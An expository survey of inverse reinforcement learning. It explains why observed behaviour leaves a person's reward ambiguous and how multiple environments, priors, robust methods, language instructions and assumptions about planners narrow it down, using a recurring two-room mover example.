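In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or square y has a smaller reward that the agent collects only when y is on the way. When the walls are moved, the agent's behaviour in one layout shows that it does value y. In another layout, it goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which helps show how much less y is worth.

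Amin and Singh first suppose that the experimenter can create any dynamics and that the reward depends only on the state. The experimenter can then find the best state by a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs the states and gives the agent two actions, one to stay where it is and one to move to the other state in the pair. An optimal agent ends up in the state it prefers. A single experiment can test all pairs at once and eliminate half the candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

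The experimenter then makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, the agent can either stay for ever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it gambles, the experimenter raises α, and if it stays, the experimenter lowers it. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the value of the state on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

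R(s) = 1 − α

Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty about every state at once. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 27 experiments, ten for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles. The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

An experimenter cannot build a room that sends a person to their favourite place with probability 0.7, so Amin and Singh also consider the case where the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments. At each step, their algorithm picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards. An experiment adds less when earlier ones have already ruled out the same candidates, and Amin and Singh use this property to prove that their greedy algorithm needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible plan.

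The algorithm was tested on mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. For the best method that used only one maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5 points. Adding mazes chosen by the algorithm made the reward estimates much more accurate.

### Two discount factors or two sets of dynamics

Amin and Singh need many experiments because an optimal agent's behaviour does not show how much better one action is than another. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator's behaviour does show this, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments can then be enough to recover the reward up to a constant. They assume that the observer knows β, the discount factors and the dynamics, and that the reward depends only on the state and action.

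Their proof starts from the potential shaping that a single policy leaves open. Every reward that fits the policy π has the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The observer knows the first term, but V, the demonstrator's soft value function, could be any function of the state. Now suppose that the observer also sees a demonstrator with the same reward and a different discount factor or different dynamics. Marking everything that belongs to this demonstrator with a 2 gives

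R(s, a) = (1/β) log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

Both right-hand sides equal the same reward, so they equal each other:

(1/β) log [π(a | s) / π₂(a | s)] = V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)] − V(s) + γE[V(s′)]

The left-hand side is known. The equation holds for every state and action, while the unknowns are only two numbers per state, V(s) and V₂(s). Any two solutions differ by functions w and w₂ that satisfy

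w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)] for every s and a

Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if this is possible only when w or w₂ is constant. When the environments have this property, the observer knows one of the value functions up to a constant, so the formula for R gives the reward up to a constant. The observer also knows the reward's scale, because β is known.

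Observing the mover under two discount factors can distinguish the trip reward from the stay reward even while the door is locked. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the maximum causal entropy mover crosses from X with probability 0.77 under both rewards. Lowering γ to 0.2 changes this probability to 0.85 under the trip reward and 0.61 under the stay reward. The lower γ doesn't reduce the value of a reward the mover gets for crossing, but it does reduce the value of one that only starts on the following step.

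A deadline can have a similar effect. With one move left, a mover with the trip reward still gains 1 by crossing, while a mover with the stay reward gains nothing because it will have no time to spend in Y. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour up to a deadline can identify the reward up to a constant in a single environment. For this to work, the reward must stay the same over time, the observer must know what the final state is worth, and the agent's choices must have varied enough effects on where it spends its time.

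### What happened to potential shaping?

Cao and colleagues consider a smaller class of rewards, which lets them recover the reward up to a constant by changing the dynamics. Without that restriction, changing the dynamics would not be enough, because potential shaping leaves behaviour the same under any dynamics.

After the trip reward is shaped with a potential of 2 on Y, choosing to cross from Y earns −1 when the door is locked, because the mover stays in Y, and −2 when the door has a handle. A single reward function can give both values if rewards can depend on the next state. If rewards can depend only on the state and action, crossing from Y must earn the same reward in both environments, so the shaped reward is not a candidate.

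Cao and colleagues note that replacing each next-state reward by its average loses no generality in a single environment. It does lose generality across two environments, because the averages can change when the dynamics change. For example, under the stay reward, choosing to cross from Y earns 1 when the door is locked and 0 when it opens, so the reward doesn't depend only on the state and action.

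Suppose an observer watches a mover with the stay reward before and after someone fits the handle, and assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. The two environments are value-distinguishing, and one reward fits the mover's behaviour in both, up to a constant:

| State and action | Recovered reward |
|---|---|
| Wait in X | 0 |
| Cross from X | −1 |
| Wait in Y | 2 |
| Cross from Y | 2 |

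This is the stay reward after shaping with a potential of −2 on Y. A robot with a discount factor of 0.5 can safely use it with any arrangement of doors. A robot with a discount factor of 0.2 would never leave X, because crossing gives an immediate reward of −1 and the later rewards in Y total only 0.5 after discounting. With the true stay reward, the same robot would go to Y. The observer has found the only reward in the class that fits, but the class does not include the true reward.

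If rewards can depend on the next state, changing the dynamics can at best remove the ambiguity from S'-redistribution, leaving potential shaping. Changing only the discount factor can remove potential shaping, because a shaping term leaves behaviour unchanged only for the discount factor in its formula, but it cannot remove S'-redistribution. While the door is locked, for example, an observer cannot learn the reward for leaving Y by changing the discount factor. To identify the full reward up to a constant, the observer has to vary both the dynamics and the discount factor.

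Restricting the class of possible rewards reduces the evidence needed to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough if the reward depends only on the state. For deterministic dynamics, chains of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can move to either of them from the same state by choosing different actions. This condition fails if, for example, the agent always alternates between daytime and night-time states. Adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward would then leave its behaviour unchanged.

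Restricting rewards to states would also have ruled out the trip reward before the observer saw anything. Crossing into Y and staying in Y both end in Y, and crossing from X and waiting in X both start in X, so a reward for being in a room can't apply to the trip alone. If the person does enjoy the trip, an observer who uses this restriction will infer the wrong reward.

### Enough for the next environment

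Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition of Cao and colleagues into one that a computer can check. For each action a, let Tₐ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Put the matrices

[I − γ₁Tₐ¹, I − γ₂Tₐ²]

for all the actions on top of one another, where I is the identity matrix and the superscripts mark the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the result, which is the number of independent columns, is one less than twice the number of states. In the two rooms the rank must be 3, and watching the mover with the door locked and then open meets the condition.

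Some environments can never meet this condition. Suppose the state includes the weather, which affects the agent but is beyond its control. Adding a bonus for every sunny day does not change the agent's decisions, so no number of demonstrators can reveal whether the reward includes it. Rolland and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity always arises when part of the state changes independently of both the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Such variables are common in economics, where firms respond to demand and prices that they do not control.

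A robot can often act well without the missing information about the reward. Rolland and colleagues consider two demonstrators in known environments and a robot that will work in a third. They show that every reward that fits both demonstrators produces the right behaviour in the third environment if and only if watching someone there would not narrow down the reward any further. Otherwise, some reward fits both demonstrators but makes the robot do worse than it could. A designer can check this condition from the dynamics and discount factors, without collecting any data in the new environment.

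One test of the idea used a grid where wind pushes the agent off course. Demonstrations from four demonstrators who faced different wind patterns were not enough to identify the full reward, and adding more demonstrators did not narrow it down further. Even so, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under winds that none of the four had faced.

They found something similar in a standard model of how a firm invests. Observing firms at two levels of volatility did not identify the reward, but it was enough to predict investment when volatility was more than ten times as high. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could recover it exactly.

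Demonstrations from a single environment can also give a definite answer if the observer adds an assumption about the reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy before they transfer the reward to a new environment. They study how errors in the learned reward affect the new policy, and show that estimating the reward and the new policy together makes the result less sensitive to some of these errors than estimating one after the other.

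But better estimation cannot correct a wrong assumption. Suppose a mover behind the locked door has the stay reward, and an observer watching it assumes that waiting earns 0 in both rooms. The trip reward is then the only state-action reward that fits, and a robot that uses it will go back and forth as soon as the door opens.

### How different the environments must be

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. Two environments can satisfy it and still be too similar to be useful when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, one worth 1 per step and the other worth 0. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, one action in one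 state has a very slight effect.

The rank condition holds no matter how small the effect is. But an agent that can hardly influence anything behaves almost the same whether the good state is rewarded or penalised. The reward with its sign reversed therefore fits the first demonstrator perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the good state, a robot with the reversed reward tries to leave, which lowers its return by about 4.8.

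Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a graded one. In each environment, some changes to the reward cannot be detected from the demonstrator's behaviour. These changes form a space, and the angles between two environments' spaces measure how much their undetectable changes differ. If the angles are large enough, a reward that nearly fits both demonstrators will work nearly as well as the true reward under any dynamics. They also prove a guarantee for a single demonstrator, but only for small changes to the dynamics.

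If demonstrations are hard to collect, it helps to choose the environments carefully. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the learner design each new environment in response to what it has seen so far. In a test with hidden lava, the learner located every goal and most of the lava squares. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add guarantees on how many demonstrations such a learner needs. Their algorithm first goes through each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

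In one test, the learner could choose among 100 mazes with three possible goals. When it chose actively from the start, it needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy it reached with 100 when it went through the mazes in turn. The learner often picked mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was better than any other.

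Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards in 1,000 unseen environments. When the ten training environments differed from one another to a similar degree, the worst loss was 0.18 after 100 demonstrations in one environment and 0.03 after 100 spread over all ten. When some of the ten were near-duplicates and others were unusual, the worst loss was 0.24 with one environment, 0.20 with all ten in turn and 0.13 with active selection. Some loss remains partly because performance in a new environment can depend on aspects of the reward that no training environment reveals. Villin and colleagues prove that more demonstrations reduce the rest of the loss, but only a better set of environments can reduce this part.

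### A robot that watches a person

All these methods assume that the reward stays the same from one environment to the next and that the person adapts to each one. A commuter who keeps to the old route after a new road opens may not have noticed the road, but a robot that assumes the commuter has adapted will conclude that the commuter dislikes it.

The robot must also know what changed. Its equations contain the probabilities of each outcome and the person's discount factor, a measure of patience that the robot can't observe directly. Finding two people who want the same thing but differ in patience by a known amount would be even harder. Changes in the dynamics are easier to arrange. Villin and colleagues suggest that a robotics laboratory could vary the weight, friction or starting position of the objects a person handles, and that a driving simulator could vary the state of the road.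 In someone's home, a robot would mostly have to wait for a change such as a blocked corridor or a broken lift. Rolland and colleagues point out that one person in a changing environment can replace several demonstrators, if the person adjusts to the changes.

People also do not choose exactly as the maximum causal entropy model predicts. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to a wider family of noisy demonstrators, but leave open whether any of these models describes people better. Villin and colleagues allow the person to depart from the assumed model, for instance because the robot has the wrong β. Their guarantees then include an extra error proportional to how far the person's behaviour falls short of the model's optimum. Their experiments used simulated demonstrators in environments of at most 49 states.

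What the robot assumes a reward can depend on matters as much as which environments it observes. A household robot might assume that a person's reward depends on which room they are in, when the person actually cares about the walk between rooms. Varying the doors will not reveal the mistake if some room-based reward fits the person's behaviour after every change the robot sees. If the robot also does not know how the person plans, some ambiguity will remain however many environments it observes.

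## How algorithms choose among the rewards that fit

A robot that has watched a person in only one environment still has to act in others, so its learning algorithm must either choose one reward or plan with several. When several rewards fit the demonstrations, the choice depends on something else, such as a formula, a convention, the starting point of a numerical search or further evidence about the person.

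Further evidence differs from the other ways of choosing a reward because it depends on what the person wants. Behind the locked door, a mover with the trip reward and a mover with the stay reward produce the same demonstrations. An algorithm that uses only those demonstrations will therefore return the same reward for both, and will be wrong about at least one of them once someone fits the handle.

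### The widest margin

The first algorithm in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the demonstrator's whole policy, the dynamics and the discount factor, and assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition that such a reward must meet. Every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, so the demonstrated action a\* is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

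E[V(s′) | s, a\*] ≥ E[V(s′) | s, a] for every s and a

A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition. To find a more informative reward, the algorithm maximises the gap between the two sides, summed over the states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) also list a cap on the size of the rewards, which stops the gap from growing without limit, and a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute values, which favours rewards that are zero in most states.

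In the locked rooms, let R(X) and R(Y) be the rewards for each step that begins in X or Y. Crossing at once gives V(Y) = 2R(Y) and V(X) = R(X) + R(Y), so the gap in X is R(Y) − R(X). In Y there is no gap, because both actions lead to the same place. With rewards capped at 1 in either direction, the algorithm maximises

R(Y) − R(X) − λ(|R(X)| + |R(Y)|)

If λ is above 1, the chosen rewards are zero for both X and Y. If λ is below 1, they are 1 for Y and −1 for X, though nothing in the mover's behaviour suggests that it dislikes X as much as it likes Y. A robot with these rewards would stay in Y after someone fitted the handle, which suits a person with the stay reward but not one with the trip reward.

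Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, compare this rule to maximising opportunity cost, meaning how much more the agent gains from its choice than it would from the next-best alternative. Using the rule means assuming that the person had strong reasons for every choice. Someone who barely preferred one route to another would appear to have as strong a preference as someone who hated the alternative.

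### Maximum entropy settles the behaviour, not the reward

Large margins are also hard to find when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because there may be no reward that makes the observed behaviour clearly better than everything else. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method for learning from imperfect drivers. Their algorithm takes recorded paths, the dynamics and a list of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. They model the reward as a weighted sum of those features.

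The algorithm first averages the feature counts φ over the demonstrated paths. Many probability distributions over paths have the same average counts. Among them, the algorithm picks the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path over another except as far as the features require. When the dynamics are deterministic, this distribution has the form

P(ξ | w) = exp(w · φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where ξ is a path, w holds the feature weights and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly compares the demonstrated counts with the counts that the current weights predict, and moves each weight in the direction that closes the gap.

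Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They then used it to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips from their start and end points. For 53 per cent of these trips, the model's most likely route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance driven. The figure was 47 per cent for a maximum margin method and 43 per cent for predicting the fastest route.

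The maximum entropy principle selects one distribution over paths from the many that match the feature counts. The reward remains ambiguous because several sets of weights can produce that distribution, and the principle gives no basis for choosing among them.

The locked rooms show this with two features, the discounted number of trips from X to Y and the discounted number of steps spent in Y. Both counts are 1 if the mover crosses at once, 0.5 if it waits one step first, and 0 if it never crosses. Because the two counts are equal on every path, only the sum of the weights affects the predictions. Weights of (1, 0), which give the trip reward, and (0, 1), which give the stay reward, therefore fit equally well. So do weights of (5, −4), which reward the trip and penalise each step spent in Y.

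An ordinary gradient search that starts from (0, 0) changes both weights by the same amount at every step and ends with half the reward on each. A search that starts elsewhere ends with a different split. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that an algorithm could converge to any of the rewards that its data cannot separate. When the door opened, the robot with the even split would stay in Y only because its search started at (0, 0).

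Maximum entropy rules out some rewards that would remain possible if the demonstrator were assumed to be optimal, because it assumes a link between the reward and the person's mistakes. For instance, a mover with a reward of zero would wait in X half the time, so a mover that usually crosses cannot have that reward. Potential shaping still leaves the predictions unchanged. This is also true of the causal version of the method, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called the most popular formulation of IRL.

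Ziebart and colleagues rely on Abbeel and Ng's 2004 result that a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature counts does as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are. The learner can therefore have the wrong weights and still perform well in the environment where it watched the demonstrator, so good performance there doesn't show that the weights are right.

### Keeping several rewards

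Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for each candidate reward. It starts from a prior, the probabilities that the designer gives to the rewards before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies each by the probability of the observed actions under that reward:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π π(a | s, R)

Here D is the data and the product runs over the observed state-action pairs. The method usually assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

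Each crossing from X is equally probable under the trip reward and the stay reward, so the odds between the two rewards stay at their prior value however many demonstrations the robot sees. The posterior retains this uncertainty, and the robot can take it into account. Suppose the robot gives the trip reward probability p and the stay reward probability 1 − p. Once the door opens, going back and forth has an expected return of 4p/3, while crossing once and staying in Y has a return of 1 under either reward. The robot should therefore stay in Y unless p is above 0.75.

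The prior is still an assumption, but a designer can change it and see whether the robot's plan changes too.

Ziebart and colleagues instead object to the model of behaviour. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A model that chooses action by action gives the separate route a probability of 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. It gives different probabilities for the journey back. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. In the taxi test, the action-by-action model reached the 90 per cent mark on 51 per cent of trips at best, so the practical difference was small.

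A designer may have no basis for a prior at all. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use only the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the data. They say that most existing methods take an arbitrary member of this set and proceed as if it were the true reward. Their method instead picks the output x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

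x = argmin max L(R, x)

The maximum runs over all rewards R in the feasible set, and L is the loss from using x if R is the true reward. The output can be a policy, a prediction or a reward, depending on what the user needs.

If only the trip and stay rewards remain and the robot must choose between its two plans, it should stay in Y, because that loses at most 1/3, while going back and forth could lose 1. The robot does better still if it chooses at random, going back and forth with probability 1/4 and otherwise staying in Y, because its expected loss is then 1/4 under either reward.

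In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person, Alice, places different values on three objects along a road. The learner must use six pieces of her feedback to estimate how much more she would like one way of driving than another. The rewards that fit give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback does not establish which way of driving she prefers. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

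When an algorithm outputs a reward, the robust choice can lie outside the feasible set, much as the centre of a ring is not on the ring. A robot could then do better using a reward that the person certainly does not have.

This approach calculates how much worse the robot could perform because information about the person is missing, though it doesn't supply that information. If the possible loss in performance is too large, the designer knows to collect more feedback before using the robot.

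### Fixing one action's reward by convention

Economists faced the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, and mostly solved it by convention. In his 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, John Rust specified the payoff from replacement, which reflects the cost of a new engine, as part of the model. Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that fixing the reward of one action in every state determines all the other rewards, if the dynamics and discount factor are known. Kang calls the fixed action the anchor and sets its reward to zero.

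The calculation begins with the demonstrator's soft value function, which satisfies

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s)

where a₀ is the anchor action and the average is over the states it can lead to. The unknown rewards have dropped out, so the observer can solve this equation from the choice probabilities alone. Ratios of those probabilities then show how much better or worse each action is than the anchor, and the Bellman equation turns the resulting Q-values into rewards.

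The maximum causal entropy mover behind the locked door, with β = 2, waits in X with probability 0.2285 and in Y with probability 0.5. With waiting as the anchor, these probabilities give V(X) = 1.48 and V(Y) = 0.69. Waiting in X is therefore worth half of 1.48, or 0.74. The choice probabilities in X imply that crossing is worth 0.61 more, or 1.35. Subtracting the discounted value of Y, 0.35, leaves a reward of 1 for crossing. The other rewards are zero, so the result is the trip reward, whichever of the two rewards the mover had.

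Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any behaviour the model allows can be explained by a reward that is zero for the anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that, in the environment where the data came from, every reward that fits gives the same difference in return between any two policies, so an analyst can compare policies there without choosing an anchor.

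A new environment is another matter. The table shows two conventions that fit the same behaviour behind the locked door equally well.

| Convention | Reward that follows | What a robot does once the door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting earns 0 | 1 for crossing from X, 0 for everything else | Goes back and forth |
| Crossing earns 0 | −0.5 for waiting in X, 0 for everything else | Leaves Y or stays there, with no preference |

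The problem lies in the potential shaping that turns the true reward R into the normalised one:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The average depends on the dynamics. When the dynamics change, the harmless shaping term changes too, but the robot keeps the numbers it calculated under the old dynamics. Even if R itself stays the same, the robot's reward for an action is then wrong by

γ(Eold[Φ(s′)] − Enew[Φ(s′)])

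For a mover with the stay reward, setting the reward for waiting to zero is equivalent to shaping with a potential of 2 on Y. While the door is locked, waiting in Y and choosing to cross from Y both leave the mover in Y, so both have a shaped reward of 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0.

Once the door opens, choosing to cross takes the mover to X and earns nothing, so the shaped reward for that choice should be 0 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = −2, but the robot still uses 0. Half of this error comes from the formula, and the other half arises because choosing to cross no longer earns the stay reward. Without the penalty of 2, the robot has no reason to stay in Y.

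An anchor can provide evidence about the reward if it is based on a known quantity, rather than set to zero for the analyst's convenience. For example, if a bus company knows what a new engine costs, that figure is evidence about its reward that the replacement records don't contain.

Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method from 2017, is designed to learn the split between reward and potential instead of fixing it in advance. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the robot's, using a score made up of a reward part and a shaping part. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely, the score equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which is already known from the choice probabilities. The split is unique only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic, the data cover a suitably connected set of states, and training reaches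 an exact equilibrium. Much of this uniqueness comes from restricting the reward to states.

### Assuming a simple reward

Shehab and colleagues study people whose rewards may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse. Suppose a mover behind the locked door has a deadline and the stay reward. Crossing is worth 0.75 to it with three moves left, 0.5 with two and nothing with one. A mover whose trip reward shrank from 0.75 to 0.5 to 0 would behave the same way, but that explanation needs a new reward at every step instead of one fixed reward.

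One of Shehab and colleagues' algorithms picks the explanation in which the reward changes the fewest times. It works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour, and starts a new period when none can. They prove that this greedy procedure finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time.

The other algorithm assumes that the rewards at all times are combinations of a few unknown features. A table in which each column holds the rewards for one time step therefore has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so the algorithm minimises a standard convex substitute, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values.

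In a simulated grid of 25 squares with five changes of reward, the first algorithm found every change when it knew the exact policy. When it had only demonstrations, it needed 8 million trajectories to find all five. It found 3.5 changes on average with 1 million trajectories, and only about one with 200,000. Too little data makes a person's wishes look more constant than they are.

The low-rank rewards also worked well in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that were hard to leave. Shehab and colleagues scored each method by the log-likelihood it gave to the true agent's behaviour. In the grid with barriers, the low-rank method scored −1.252, close to the true reward's −1.250, while a maximum entropy method with a fixed reward scored −1.324.

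The true rewards in these tests had the structure the algorithms assumed. A simple reward is a reasonable guess when a person's wishes are stable, but the demonstrations cannot confirm it, because more complicated rewards fit them just as well. Someone who gradually tires of a task may have no period of constant reward for the first algorithm to find.

### Demonstrators with known shortcomings

Imperfect demonstrations can add information if the learner knows how imperfect they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each demonstrator k a limit εₖ on the return it loses, and keep only the rewards that respect every limit:

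J(π⋆) − J(πₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k

Here π⋆ is the best policy for the candidate reward. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can shrink but never grow. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator has a low enough limit and spends enough time on steps that no earlier demonstrator has tried.

An optimal mover never enters room Z, which has no way out. Its behaviour shows only that going to Z is no better than going to Y. If another mover with the same reward goes straight to Z, and the learner knows that this loses at most 0.2, then going to Z must be worth within 0.2 of going to Y. But no such demonstrator could separate the trip reward from the stay reward behind the locked door, because every policy has the same return under both.

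Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how much return the truly best policy lost when judged by the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

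They also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks from five demonstrators, each limited to one of five tools. The learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, against 32 per cent for maximum entropy. A constant reward would have scored 50 per cent.

A constant reward also satisfies every constraint, so the algorithm still needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse.

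The method depends on the limits being right, because a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. A supervisor who has measured an operator's performance can supply evidence for the limits. When nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune, in which case the limits are assumptions rather than evidence.

### Telling the robot what matters

A person can also say what they care about. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) explains the method with the example of a robot that brings coffee to someone on a video call and should keep away from both the person and the laptop. A demonstration alone could mean that the robot should avoid the laptop, stay near the person or move in a curve.

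A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then marks each component of the state as relevant or irrelevant. The algorithm fits a maximum entropy reward to the demonstrations and adds a penalty whenever an irrelevant component affects the reward:

loss = LIRL + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

LIRL measures how poorly the reward fits the demonstrations, mⱼ is 1 if component j is marked relevant and 0 otherwise, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to that component. A penalty is safer than deleting the component, because the demonstrations can still outweigh a mistaken mark. In the tests, deletion performed poorly when a language model supplied the marks.

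If an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model first compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points, then suggests what the person may have meant. A detour around a table, for example, suggests that the person meant "Stay away from the table". The correct meaning was among the model's suggestions 76 per cent of the time.

In simulation, an earlier method that used language without the masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm, covering 50 preferences. Masks from the language model reduced regret by 45 per cent compared with the earlier method, and perfectly accurate masks reduced it by 59 per cent.

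The instruction is new evidence, since a person who cared about something else would have given a different one. The language model adds its own assumptions about what people usually mean. Given clear instructions, it found every relevant component, but about a fifth of the components it marked as relevant were irrelevant. With vague instructions that nobody had clarified, this share rose to almost half, and the model missed 9 per cent of the relevant components.

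A mask also shows only which parts of the state matter, not how they matter. The trip reward and the stay reward both depend on the mover's position, so marking position as relevant would not distinguish between them. The person would have to say whether they like being in Y or getting there, and the robot would need a form of reward that can represent either preference.

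## Telling goals apart from mistakes

Suppose the door now opens from both sides, and a mover goes to Y and stays there. A rational mover with the stay reward would do this, but so would a mover with the trip reward that looks only one step ahead. From X it crosses, because crossing earns 1 and waiting earns nothing. In Y neither action earns anything immediately, so it stays, although going back to X would let it make the trip again. An observer who added the handle to tell the two rewards apart could still choose the wrong one without knowing how far ahead the mover plans.

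### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever process, rational or not, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's biases and oversights. The observer sees only the policy that results:

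p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing that the observer already knows the environment and the person's whole policy. Such an observer can predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer would add nothing. They then prove that for any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy when given that reward. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

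Several pairs fit the mover that goes to Y and stays:

| Planner | Reward | What the mover is like |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for each step spent in Y | It likes being in Y and acts sensibly |
| Greedy: looks one step ahead, and stays put in a tie | 1 for each trip from X to Y | It likes the trip but does not think ahead |
| Anti-rational: picks the policy with the lowest return | −1 for each step spent in Y | It hates being in Y and always does the worst thing |
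| Indifferent: follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |
| Greedy | 1 for crossing from X and 1 for waiting in Y | It wants to do exactly what it does |

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "degenerate" for planner-reward pairs like the mover that wants nothing or the one that wants to do exactly what it does. These pairs only restate the behaviour, much as the reward log π(a | s) does. Observing behaviour in more environments helps with Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, but it would not help here, because an observer can always find a planner that makes any reward fit the new behaviour.

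A robot that cannot tell which reward is right cannot count on finding a cautious policy that does fairly well under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

The reason is that every reward R has a negative, −R, and the best policy for one is the worst for the other. If J is the expected return under R, a policy's regrets under R and −R add up to a fixed amount:

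[max J − J(π)] + [J(π) − min J] = max J − min J

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half of the total. In the open rooms, the best return under the stay reward is 1 and the worst is 0. A robot that goes to Y and stays loses nothing if the person likes Y, and loses 1 if the person hates it. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between going to Y and never leaving X loses 0.5 on average either way, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

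Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an example of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Results of this kind usually matter less once the learner prefers simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but scientists can still choose one by trying the smooth ones first. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity is not enough to tell goals apart from mistakes.

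They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. A program that outputs the pair can also output the policy, with a little extra code to run the planner on the reward. A program that outputs the policy can in turn output the indifferent pair, with a little extra code for a planner that ignores its input. Together these give

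K(indifferent pair) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the two extra pieces of code. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the indifferent one. The same reasoning covers the greedy planner that wants to do exactly what it does.

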